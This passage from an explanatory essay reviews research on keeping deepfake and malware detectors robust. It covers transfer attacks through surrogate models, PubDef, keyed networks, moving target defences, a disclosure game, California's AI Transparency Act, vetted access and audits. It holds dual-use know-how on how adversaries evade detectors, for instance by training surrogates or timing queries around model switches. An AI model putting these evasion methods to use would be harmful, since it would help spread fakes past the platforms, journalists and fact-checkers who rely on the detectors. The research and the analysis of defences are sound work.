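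Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that training can matter more than architecture for whether attacks transfer between models. Attacks could transfer less well between two image classifiers with the same architecture, if only one had adversarial training, than between two adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures. An owner who hides a model's architecture but discloses its adversarial training may therefore be giving attackers the more useful information.

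### How well does PubDef work?

Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef against 264 attacks, one for each pairing of 24 public models with 11 attack methods. They report accuracy under the most damaging attack. The table compares PubDef with an undefended model and with the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
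|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef's accuracy on ImageNet under attack is 62.3% with a slightly different training method. Assuming that no attack turned a wrong classification into a correct one, the strongest attack succeeded on about 8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 20% of the ImageNet pictures that PubDef had classified correctly. For the adversarially trained models, the rates were 19% and 43%.

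PubDef also loses little accuracy on unaltered pictures, whereas adversarial training loses 11 to 17 points. In ordinary adversarial training, the developer has to keep attacking the model as it changes. PubDef's attacks come from fixed public models, so the developer can prepare them in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that this roughly halves the computing needed for a 50-pass training run.

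The model was trained against only three or four of the 264 attacks. The strongest of the others lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points more on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 points more on ImageNet than the strongest attack used in training. Attacks built on four public models at once did no better than the best attack built on one, although Sitawarin and colleagues left more sophisticated combinations for later work.

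The strongest attack on the ImageNet model, a ResNet-50, came from a public ResNet-50. This fits the evidence that sharing a backbone helps an adversary, but one case could be a coincidence.

These results probably overstate how well PubDef would resist an adversary who can try several versions of the same picture. The figures for attacked pictures come from the single attack that worked best over the whole test set, but different attacks may succeed on different pictures, as they did with the sixty deepfake detectors. Because PubDef's adversary may submit more than one input, it would be useful to also report the share of pictures that PubDef classifies correctly under all 264 attacks.

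PubDef was also tested on general image classifiers rather than deepfake detectors. When Serrano, Umlil and Thomas trained deepfake detectors in a similar way, the protection didn't extend to images from another dataset. PubDef might have the same weakness when a new generator appears.

### If the weights leak or the queries continue

PubDef works only while its weights stay secret. An ordinary white-box attack, which uses the weights, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Adversarially trained models keep some of their accuracy under such an attack, so an owner who switches from one to PubDef gains everyday accuracy but loses the protection that would remain if the weights leaked. PubDef is therefore unsuitable for a detector inside a browser or an antivirus program, where outsiders can extract the weights.

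PubDef also needs separate protection against query-based attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against an attack that sees the model's scores, both with and without a defence that adds random noise to each input.

| Model | Unaltered | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubDef, no noise | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef, less noise | 92.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
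| PubDef, more noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Adversarial training, no noise | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial training, more noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| No other defence, more noise | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |

The lower noise level reduces PubDef's accuracy on unaltered pictures by 3.5 points and raises its accuracy after 1,000 queries by almost 67 points. The higher level reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures by another 3.7 points and raises accuracy after 1,000 queries by only 4.2 more. At that level PubDef is less than a point better than adversarial training under attack, so its main remaining advantage is about four points on unaltered pictures.

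Most of the protection against queries comes from the noise, which raises even an otherwise undefended model from 0.2% to 66.2%. But noise may cause too many false alarms for a detector. If it made an extra 7% of genuine portraits look fake, a platform would wrongly flag 70,000 more in every million. Limits on accounts and uploads might do less harm.

### An adversary who trains a surrogate

PubDef's most important assumption is that the adversary can't train a model. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that suitable training data may not be public, or that training may take more expertise and money than the attack is worth. But they concede that a dedicated, well-financed attacker could probably train one by gathering data and either paying people to label it or using the target's outputs as labels. That model might bypass the defence.

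The assumption already looks doubtful for deepfake detectors, since Carlini and Farid trained their own surrogate and DeepfakeBench's training code is public. PubDef's code is also public, so an adversary could train a PubDef model against the same public models the owner used, and that model might share many of the target's remaining weaknesses.

Only one skilled person has to build the tool, because others can then use it. An owner who relies on attackers' lack of skill is therefore assuming that nobody with the necessary skill will bother, which is much riskier than assuming that the typical user of a face-swapping app can't train a neural network.

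Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested an adversary who can train models in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Their target was Magika, which is not a PubDef model but a neural network that Gmail used to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. A file sent to the wrong scanner is more likely to get through. Google had released Magika publicly, and Gmail was using the same weights, so an attack on the public copy was a white-box attack on Gmail's copy.

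The obvious remedy was to keep the design but train a new, private copy with different random starting values and a different order of examples. Nasr and colleagues simulated this by letting the adversary train a substitute on similar data. When the adversary could change ten bytes of a file, attacks developed against one substitute fooled the target 35% of the time, compared with 90% for attacks developed against the target itself. As the adversary trained more substitutes and attacked them together, the success rate approached that of a direct attack.

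Nasr and colleagues then gave the private model a different architecture from the public one. Attacks developed using only the public model transferred notably less often than attacks between models with the same architecture. This is direct evidence that changing the architecture can help an owner whose earlier design is already public. But an adversary could regain some of the lost success by training several substitutes with different depths, filter sizes and layer widths. All of these models were variants of Magika's convolutional design, so the experiment doesn't show how well a completely different kind of network would have resisted the attacks.

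Nasr and colleagues found that none of the standard defences they tried reduced transfer enough, and developed their own, which Google has deployed. Against the defended model, a highly resourced adversary had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Before the defence, changing 13 bytes was enough to succeed 90% of the time, even when the altered files still had to work. In these tests, the adversary knew how the owner trained the model, and the owner kept only the random choices and a small set of secrets private. Nasr and colleagues compare this private information to a cryptographic key.

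### When does a secret count as a key?

The random seeds used to train Magika did not work like secret keys, even though a seed, like a key, is short, random and easy to replace. An attack developed on a model trained with one seed often worked on a model trained with another.

A secret key protects a detector only if models with the same design but different keys fail independently. Suppose an adversary knows everything about a detector except its key, trains a copy with a different key, and alters fakes until the copy accepts them as real. If the key works, those fakes should be no more likely to fool the real detector than fakes with random changes of the same size. If random changes get 2% of fakes through and the adversary's changes get 35% through, the two detectors still share weaknesses.

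This must also hold when the adversary trains many copies. The simple model of averaged surrogates showed that extra copies help the adversary find the part of the gradient that all the detectors share. If a key only enlarges each detector's private part, the adversary has to train more surrogates. A key that removed the common part would defeat the method, but this is hard to do because the detectors have to learn the same task and usually learn it from similar data.

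Even if detectors failed independently of one another, a private detector wouldn't be as safe as a cipher, because random changes to a fake sometimes get past it. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an adversary with 50 attempts would get through 64% of the time, so the owner would still have to limit retries.

### A key inside the network

Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Sitatapatra*, tried to build such a key. Their group included Ross Anderson, whose comparison of open and closed systems came up earlier. They imagine a company that sells the same vision system in home security cameras and in cameras for bank vaults. A burglar could buy the cheaper home camera, work out how to attack it and then use the same attack at the bank. If the two cameras had different keys, the attack should fail.

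Sitatapatra uses the key to set random scaling factors inside the network, which are meant to push differently keyed models towards different solutions. The key also sets a rule for the numbers that pass between layers, such as 2*x*² + 3*x* + 5 < 6, where *x* is any of those numbers. During training, the developer penalizes the network for breaking the rule on ordinary pictures. If a later picture makes the network break it, the system raises an alarm.

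The layers produce no negative numbers, so this rule allows values up to about 0.28. Another key in the tests, 0.1*x*² − *x* + 2 < 3, allows values up to about 10.9. Different formulas can set almost the same limit, so counting the possible formulas would overstate the number of useful keys.

Shumailov and colleagues developed attacks on a ResNet18 with one key and tested them on a ResNet18 with another, so they assumed that the adversary knew the architecture. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, along with results for the same attack on two unkeyed ResNet18s.

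| Attack | Target correct, no keys | Target correct, different keys | Alarms, different keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, changes up to 5 out of 255 | 50.2% | 59.4% | 1.2% |
| One step, changes up to 13 out of 255 | Not reported | 44.7% | 0.8% |
| PGD, 50 steps | Not reported | 60.9% | 0.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 15.0% | 20.6% | 95.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 10.4% | 15.7% | 98.6% |

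The keys alone improved the target's accuracy by only 5 to 9 points. Against the Carlini-Wagner attacks, the alarm provided nearly all the protection. These attacks changed some pixels by a quarter of the full range or more, so a person might have noticed them too. The alarm hardly ever went off for smaller changes, even though the target was wrong on 39% of pictures altered by PGD, compared with about 6% of unaltered ones. An adversary with a differently keyed copy would do best to keep the changes small and accept some failures.

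The alarm also worked less well in a small network. On a LeNet5 that recognizes digits, the strongest attack reduced accuracy to 14.5% and set off the alarm for only 24% of pictures. Shumailov and colleagues attribute this to the network having few channels that can hold a key.

Similar keys gave even less protection. Attacks designed against a network with the rule 2*x*² + 4*x* + 5 < 6 worked almost as well on one with 2*x*² + 3*x* + 5 < 6, though not the other way round. With a good cipher, a key that is wrong by one digit is as useless as any other wrong key, but the owner of a keyed network has to choose keys that are far apart, which leaves fewer to choose from.

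Replacing a key means training the network again. Shumailov and colleagues accept that a separate key for every cheap camera would be impractical. They suggest one for each bank and perhaps several dozen for the mass market, so that one successful attack doesn't work on every camera. Companies that ship many copies of a detector could realistically benefit from this. A platform that runs one detector on its own servers would gain less, since its adversaries never get a copy to practise on and would have to train keyed surrogates themselves.

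Keys may also help an owner find out which device an adversary used. Shumailov and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of four keyed networks had produced an altered picture. It was right 72% of the time for one-step attacks and 40% for a mixture of attacks, compared with 25% for guessing. That could give an investigator a lead, but it is too unreliable to justify action against a customer.

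### Detectors that keep changing

If an owner can't make one secret last, replacing it often might help. Systems that switch between models, or regularly generate new ones, are called moving target defences. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested four of them on two collections of Android apps, Drebin and AndroZoo, and a collection of Windows programs called SLEIPNIR:

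- DeepMTD, which makes variants of one neural network and replaces them when the system is idle;
- Morphence, which also makes variants, gives some of them adversarial training, and replaces them after a set number of queries;
- MTDeep, which uses game theory to decide how often to use each model;
- StratDef, which deliberately combines different kinds of model and varies which one answers.

The adversary didn't know that it was attacking a moving target. In the black-box tests, it used the target's verdicts on about 1,500 programs to train four surrogates, which were a decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. It then tried only the alterations that fooled at least three surrogates on the target. The peak success rate was 96% on each Android collection and 42% on SLEIPNIR, where the adversary could add features to a program but not remove any.

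These rates include only alterations that had already passed the test on the surrogates, so they don't measure how many programs the adversary had to discard. Rashid and Such also altered lists of features instead of real files. They allowed only changes that should preserve what a program does, but some might still be hard to make in practice.

The defences often failed because they rarely changed models. MTDeep's calculations selected a single model, so it never switched. DeepMTD replaced its models only in quiet periods, so an adversary could prevent the replacement by continuing to send queries. When Rashid and Such took altered inputs that had evaded detection and resubmitted them 100 times, both systems let them through every time, as an ordinary detector would.

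Morphence replaced its models on a schedule that was easy to discover. Rashid and Such submitted the same program thousands of times and inferred from changes in the verdict that their copy of Morphence replaced its models after at most 1,000 queries. An adversary who knew this could finish a search before the next replacement. A schedule based on time or chance would have revealed less than one based on the number of queries, which users controlled.

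StratDef, the most varied of the four, did better. In the black-box test on AndroZoo, attacks through surrogates evaded it less than 1% of the time. Direct query attacks succeeded far more often, and an alteration that had worked once worked again about half the time. Choosing a model at random protects against an adversary who gets one attempt. But if an alteration evades half of the models, an adversary who can resubmit it freely will need two attempts on average.

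Requiring every detector to accept a file can be stronger than choosing one detector at random. Suppose an owner has three detectors and an alteration has an independent 30% chance of fooling each. If the owner picks one detector at random, the alteration passes 30% of the time. If the owner rejects anything that any detector flags, it passes only 2.7% of the time. This second rule doesn't depend on hiding which detector is used. But if each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless files and their errors are independent, the combination wrongly flags almost 3% of them. Rashid and Such found that, on SLEIPNIR, none of the black-box attacks through surrogates got past a group of models with this rule, but the group raised many more false alarms than most of the other defences.

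Picking one of three detectors at random, or requiring all three to agree, works only if the detectors have different weaknesses. If the same 30% of alterations fool all three, those alterations get through under either approach. Rashid and Such therefore recommend mixing different kinds of model, as StratDef does, and assuming that adversaries will learn the settings.

Wang and colleagues warn that defences that look different can share weaknesses. They studied purifiers, programs that try to clean an altered picture before a classifier sees it. Some blur or compress the picture, and others rebuild it with an image generator. Attacks made through one public purifier succeeded against the others 80.4% of the time on average, with changes of at most 4 out of 255. Every system in this test used the same classifier behind the purifier, which gave the adversary more help than a real owner would.

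Wang and colleagues point out that switching randomly between such defences may protect very little. Before paying to run several detectors, an owner can test this by altering fakes to fool all but one of them at once, then counting how many also fool the one left out.

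## What does disclosure cost the defender, and what does secrecy cost others?

An owner who adopts a defence must also decide whether to tell anyone about it. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) calculated how much the defender loses by disclosing this. Their figures don't measure the value of keeping a detector's architecture private, because they studied image classifiers and the secret was whether a model had a defence. But their method shows how to value a secret when the adversary can adapt to it.

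### A game with one secret

Fenaux and colleagues collected 181 public image classifiers, 92 with ordinary training and 89 with some defence against adversarial examples. They used 18 as surrogates and attacked the others with nine methods, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacker couldn't query the target and had to choose between a defended and an undefended surrogate.

Fenaux and colleagues report that attacks on CIFAR-10 models worked better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. Attacks on defended models raised the error rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points when built on defended surrogates and 2.5 when built on undefended ones. The difference was larger for undefended models, whose error rate rose by 71.4 points with undefended surrogates and 19.3 with defended ones. An attacker would therefore want to know whether the owner's model is defended.

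The table shows ImageNet results for VNI-FGSM, one of the four attacks that did best against defended models. Each figure is the percentage of pictures the target misclassified, including those it would have got wrong without the attack.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.22 | 28.34 |
| Attack from an undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Attack from a defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

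If the owner reveals which kind of model is in use, the attacker picks the matching surrogate, and the error rate is 58.16% for an undefended model and 36.41% for a defended one. The owner should therefore defend the model and accept the 36.41% error rate.

An owner who keeps the choice secret can make it at random. Let *q* be the probability of using the undefended model. The expected error rate is then

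- 58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 30.01 + 28.15*q* if the attacker uses an undefended surrogate;
- 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*) = 36.41 − 1.57*q* if the attacker uses a defended one.

The attacker will choose the surrogate that causes the higher error rate. The first surrogate's error rate rises with *q* and the second's falls, so the owner does best where the two are equal. This gives 29.72*q* = 6.40, or *q* = 21.53%, and an error rate of 36.07% with either surrogate. Disclosure raises the error rate to 36.41%, an increase of 0.34 percentage points, or 17 more errors on the 5,000 test pictures.

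This calculation used a defended surrogate of middling robustness. The cost is 0.53 points with the least robust defended surrogate that Fenaux and colleagues used and 0.41 points with the most robust, so it stays small whichever one the attacker has.

Nine attacks on two datasets make 18 such games. Disclosure left the owner worse off in 11 of them, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. In the other seven, the owner's best strategy was to use the same kind of model every time, so hiding the choice would not have helped. VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10 was one of these, because the defended model had the lower error rate against both surrogates. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, disclosure left the owner 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

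### Where the 0.34 points come from

Attacks from defended surrogates added 10.62 points to the error rate of undefended ImageNet models and 8.07 points to that of defended ones. The undefended models still made fewer errors under attack because their error rate on unaltered pictures was 4.12 points lower. If both kinds had been equally accurate on unaltered pictures, and the attacks had still added these amounts, the owner would have done best to defend every time, and disclosure would not have hurt the owner.

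Disclosure hurt the defender most with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, by 1.04 points. This result is better evidence that the match between surrogate and target itself matters, because attacks from the defended surrogate added 12.77 points to the error rate of defended models and 10.57 points to that of undefended ones.

Disclosure also has a narrow meaning in this game, where an owner who discloses must choose one kind of model and reveal which. An owner could instead choose the model at random, announce that it is undefended 21.53% of the time, and keep only the outcome of each draw secret. The attacker's best result would still be 36.07%, because both surrogates do equally well at that probability. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle, with the probability as the public design and each draw as a key. Like other defences that switch between models at random, this defence works only while the attacker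 has a single attempt.

Secrecy protects the defender more when the attacker makes the wrong assumption. If the owner always uses a defended model without disclosing it, an attacker who assumes the model is undefended achieves an error rate of 30.01%, 6.40 points lower than an attacker who assumes correctly. Fenaux and colleagues found that earlier research had tested transfer attacks using only undefended surrogates, so until recently many attackers might have made this mistake. Hiding an architecture family likewise helps mainly against an adversary who guesses the wrong one.

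Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, and that hiding a model's defences benefits its owner. The first point is fair, but under their rules an owner can never do better by disclosing, because disclosure only removes the option of choosing at random. Their game also has no outside reviewers who might find a flaw and no customers who need to know whether the model works, so we can use it to estimate how much disclosure harms the owner, but not whether the benefits outweigh that harm.

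Nobody seems to have analyzed the same game for architecture. Mamede and colleagues' released results would make that analysis possible for deepfake detectors. Each player would choose among six backbones instead of between defended and undefended models.

### What outsiders lose

An owner's tests can be very misleading about how well a detector works. Leibowicz and colleagues cite the Deepfake Detection Challenge, in which Facebook made a collection of fake videos for entrants to train on. The entry that came first on Facebook's own videos classified about 83% of them correctly, but it classified only about 57% of videos from real users correctly and came 905th. The best entry on the users' videos got about 65% right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

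The organizers found the drop because they had the entries and could run them on both kinds of video. Someone who buys access to a private detector may have only the seller's figure and no way to tell which kind of video it was measured on.

An overall error rate can also hide large differences between groups of people. If a platform's detector flags 1% of genuine portraits, it could be flagging 0.5% of the portraits from nine tenths of users and 5.5% of those from the remaining tenth, who would then be eleven times as likely to face a false accusation. The owner may never have checked for such a gap, and a user who is wrongly flagged can't tell whether it was bad luck or part of a pattern.

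An outsider checking the detector needs its answers on portraits whose origin is known and some information about the people in them, but doesn't need to know its architecture. Refusing queries therefore hinders both outside checks and attackers more than any other form of secrecy, including hiding the backbone's name.

Of the other facts about a detector, what it was trained on would probably be the most useful to the people who rely on it. Detectors do poorly on kinds of fake that weren't in their training data, so a journalist who knows that a tool was never trained on, for example, people inserted into crowds will know not to trust a verdict of "real" on a crowd scene. But an adversary could use the same information to choose which kind of fake to make.

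Leibowicz and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff when a platform explains why it labeled a video as fake. Naming the detection tool and the traces it found would help adversaries remove those traces next time, but a label without an explanation may persuade fewer people that the video is fake.

Reviewers looking for weaknesses benefit from seeing the design. Outsiders could find the flaws in Chrome's phishing filter and Cylance's antivirus product only because the companies had shipped the software. Well-meaning reviewers can't examine a detector this way if it runs on its owner's servers. Secrecy also hurts other defenders. Leibowicz and colleagues expect that if developers share too little, fewer people will work on detection, most defenders will miss the latest advances, and few will keep pace with the generators.

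### The detection dilemma

Leibowicz and colleagues call this conflict the detection dilemma. The more widely available a detector is, the easier it becomes to evade. Journalists and fact-checkers want detectors so that they can check suspicious videos before reporting on them. Human-rights groups have a further reason, because people who commit abuses may claim that genuine footage of them is fake. Detectors are less help against such claims because they can't establish that a video is genuine, though finding no sign of manipulation can form part of a wider check. If only the largest technology companies have good detectors, all of these groups have to work without them.

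They recommend "goldilocks exposure", which means sharing neither too much nor too little. One example they consider is a norm that academics should not publish their best detectors. This might not stop an intelligence agency, which could steal a detector or build its own. But it would stop the student in their video-editor scenario, and therefore the propagandist and the school bully who depend on the student's work. Nobody has counted how many people like them there are, and whether the norm justifies slower and less open research depends on that number.

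How much to disclose also depends on what the detector is for. A few experts can use tools that almost nobody else touches to examine a video that might affect millions of people. A web platform may run its detector billions of times, and a tool for the general public must be open to anyone. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore conclude that no single approach is best. They leave for later work the questions of who should get access, what kind of access they should have, and who chooses them.

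They are particularly concerned about poorer countries. Restrictions might work tolerably well where well-funded organizations can vet users and examine videos for them, but leave journalists elsewhere with almost nothing. They acknowledge the reply that restricted access is still better than unrestricted access to detectors that no longer work anywhere. That reply is strongest for fakes made by skilled adversaries. But much of what a local newsroom has to check comes from people using consumer apps who haven't tried to evade detection, and even a weak public detector may catch some of it.

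Another proposal, from Leibowicz and colleagues, avoids part of the dilemma by having the makers of generators add a signature or watermark to everything their tools produce, and having app stores require it. A deliberate mark is much easier to detect than accidental traces. This approach won't catch a state agency with its own generator, but it should catch people who rely on ordinary apps. California has since made something like this compulsory.

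### What does California's law require?

The California AI Transparency Act became operative on 2 August 2026. Senate Bill 1000, which took effect on 30 September, changed it substantially, so descriptions of the act from August are out of date.

The California AI Transparency Act originally applied to companies whose generators had more than a million monthly users. It required them to offer a free "AI detection tool", but as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out, this was much narrower than a general detector. It had to tell users only whether the company's own system had created or altered an image, video or recording. The requirement did not cover text.

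Senate Bill 1000 replaced it with a "disclosure verification tool", a more accurate name. *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the new rules. Anyone who makes a generator that is publicly accessible in California must now provide the tool, however few users the generator has. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029. As far as technically feasible, the provider must also put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that its generator produces. The disclosure identifies the provider, the system and its version, the time, and whether the system created or altered the content. Users can upload a file or give a web address, and the tool reports any information it finds about the generator.

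The act therefore requires access only to answers about marks. None of the duties Morrison Foerster describes would make a provider publish a detector's architecture, weights or training data. Screening portraits with its own deepfake detector doesn't oblige a platform to let anyone query that detector. If the same company also runs an image generator, it must provide a tool for that generator's output, but it can keep the general detector private.

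Large platforms do get new duties on 1 January 2027. According to *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, these include reading information about a file's origin when that information follows widely adopted standards. This duty also concerns marks rather than the platform's ability to spot an unmarked fake.

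The act pushes designs into the open in one respect. The hidden disclosures must comply with widely recognized industry standards or work alongside them, so that other companies' software can read them. Adversaries can study a widely readable format too. TechInformed describes one such standard, from a group called C2PA, which ties the information to the file cryptographically. Someone who alters it leaves evidence of tampering, even if they know exactly how the system works. The protection depends on keeping a key secret, as the security engineers recommended.

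But the cryptography doesn't stop anyone from removing the information. A picture without a mark might be a genuine photograph, a fake from a generator that doesn't add marks, or a fake whose mark someone has removed. The act requires the mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The bill's author, quoted in the committee's analysis, admits that some marking methods can't yet withstand compression, added noise or deliberate forgery. The author also worried that visible labels would lead people to assume that anything unlabelled was authentic. Senate Bill 1000 dropped the requirement that providers offer such labels.

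### Free queries and privacy

A free detection tool lets adversaries test whether they have removed a mark. The original act, as reproduced on Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.2* (2026), allowed providers to limit access only in response to "demonstrable risks to the security or integrity" of the generator. Repeated testing doesn't obviously endanger the generator, so it was unclear whether a provider could limit access to prevent it. Morrison Foerster reports that the new law permits reasonable limits to prevent malicious misuse of the tool itself.

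Other provisions restrict those limits. The tool must still be free and publicly accessible, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). A provider can't require or keep users' personal information beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the act. This protects whistleblowers and journalists but makes it harder to check identities, which is the best way to stop someone from spreading queries over many accounts. Providers may have to rely on technical limits, such as slowing down a run of nearly identical uploads. Regulators or courts will probably have to settle how strict a "reasonable" limit can be.

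Providers can meet the requirement by sending users to a suitable third-party tool. That would spare small companies the cost of building one, and users wouldn't have to try a separate tool for every generator. It would also let an adversary practise against a single service that many companies use.

The European Union's code of practice on AI-generated content also has marking and detection rules. In a statement on the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the group that negotiated those rules said they were aligned with California's and would also apply from 2 August 2026. If so, providers would presumably have to give answers about marked content but not disclose the design of their detectors. But the chairs didn't say what access the code requires, and they were comparing it with the California act as it stood before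 Senate Bill 1000, so the two may have diverged since.

### Vetted access

The laws do not cover general detectors, which journalists need most when a fake carries no mark. Leibowicz and colleagues propose several levels of access to these detectors. A few trusted organizations would share the strongest ones. Civil-society organizations acting as hubs would have access to weaker versions through a monitored service that limits queries. Each hub would vet the journalists and researchers in its network and give them logins. If a video seemed likely to do serious harm, the hub could pass it to organizations with better detectors.

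The hubs would lose their own access if they vetted people carelessly, which should discourage them from admitting adversaries. But this could also make them too cautious, and an unknown freelancer would be the easiest person to turn away. Leibowicz and colleagues also want hubs to have an incentive to share access widely. They suggest funding specialist services that examine videos for newsrooms, because a login is of limited use to someone who hasn't learned to interpret a score.

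Vetting doesn't keep every adversary out. In one invented scenario, a state agency steals a newspaper reporter's password with software that records keystrokes, then uses the detector to check its fakes before releasing them. The owner notices the spike in queries and locks the account. An agency that made only a few queries a day might have gone unnoticed, but the owner could still cut off its access once the theft was discovered. That would not be possible if the owner had handed out copies of the detector.

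It therefore matters that vetted users receive the detector's answers and not the model itself. The owner can then keep the architecture secret without making the arrangement less useful to a newsroom. Leibowicz and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, so there is no measurement of how many fakes newsrooms would catch or how soon an adversary would gain access.

### Confidential audits

A journalist with a login can check one video but can't easily measure how often the detector is wrong. If the true false-positive rate is 1%, a test on 1,000 genuine portraits will typically give an estimate between 0.4% and 1.6%. With 10,000 portraits, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%, and comparing groups of people requires a sample that large for each group. At 50 uploads a day, one account would take 200 days to submit 10,000 portraits, ten times as long as an attack that needs 1,000 queries.

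A limit that hinders attackers can therefore hinder auditors even more, unless the owner exempts the auditors. The exemption need not be very risky, because an auditor submits thousands of unrelated pictures, while an attacker usually submits many versions of the same one. The owner could reduce the risk further by running the auditor's whole test set and reporting only the totals, so that nobody outside learns the result for any particular picture. The auditor would need some assurance that the owner had tested the same detector the public encounters, and could get it by uploading a small part of the test set through ordinary accounts and checking whether the results agree.

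Totals can reveal high error rates and bias, but not how well the detector resists attack. To establish that, an auditor needs at least the architecture and training method, and preferably the weights. The auditor could then compare attacks built on a second copy of the detector with attacks built on public models, a test missing from the research on commercial detectors. The audit report could publish both success rates without naming the backbone. It might indirectly reveal whether the owner had trained the model to resist attack, but the game above suggests that this would do the owner little harm.

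California has begun to set rules for such auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Senate Bill 813 establishes a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and that Assembly Bill 1405 creates a registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law, as CBS News describes them, is specifically about detectors. A compliance audit would also need a legal standard to check against, and the AI Transparency Act sets none for the accuracy of a platform's private deepfake detector. For now, a detector's owner would probably have to volunteer for the kind of audit described here, or a large customer would have to insist on one.

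An audit also goes out of date quickly. If the owner retrains the detector every few months to keep up with new generators, last year's report gives error rates for a model that is no longer in use. The auditor would have to repeat at least the basic tests after each major update, using fakes the owner hasn't seen. Otherwise the owner could train on the test pictures, deliberately or not, and pass without improving the detector.
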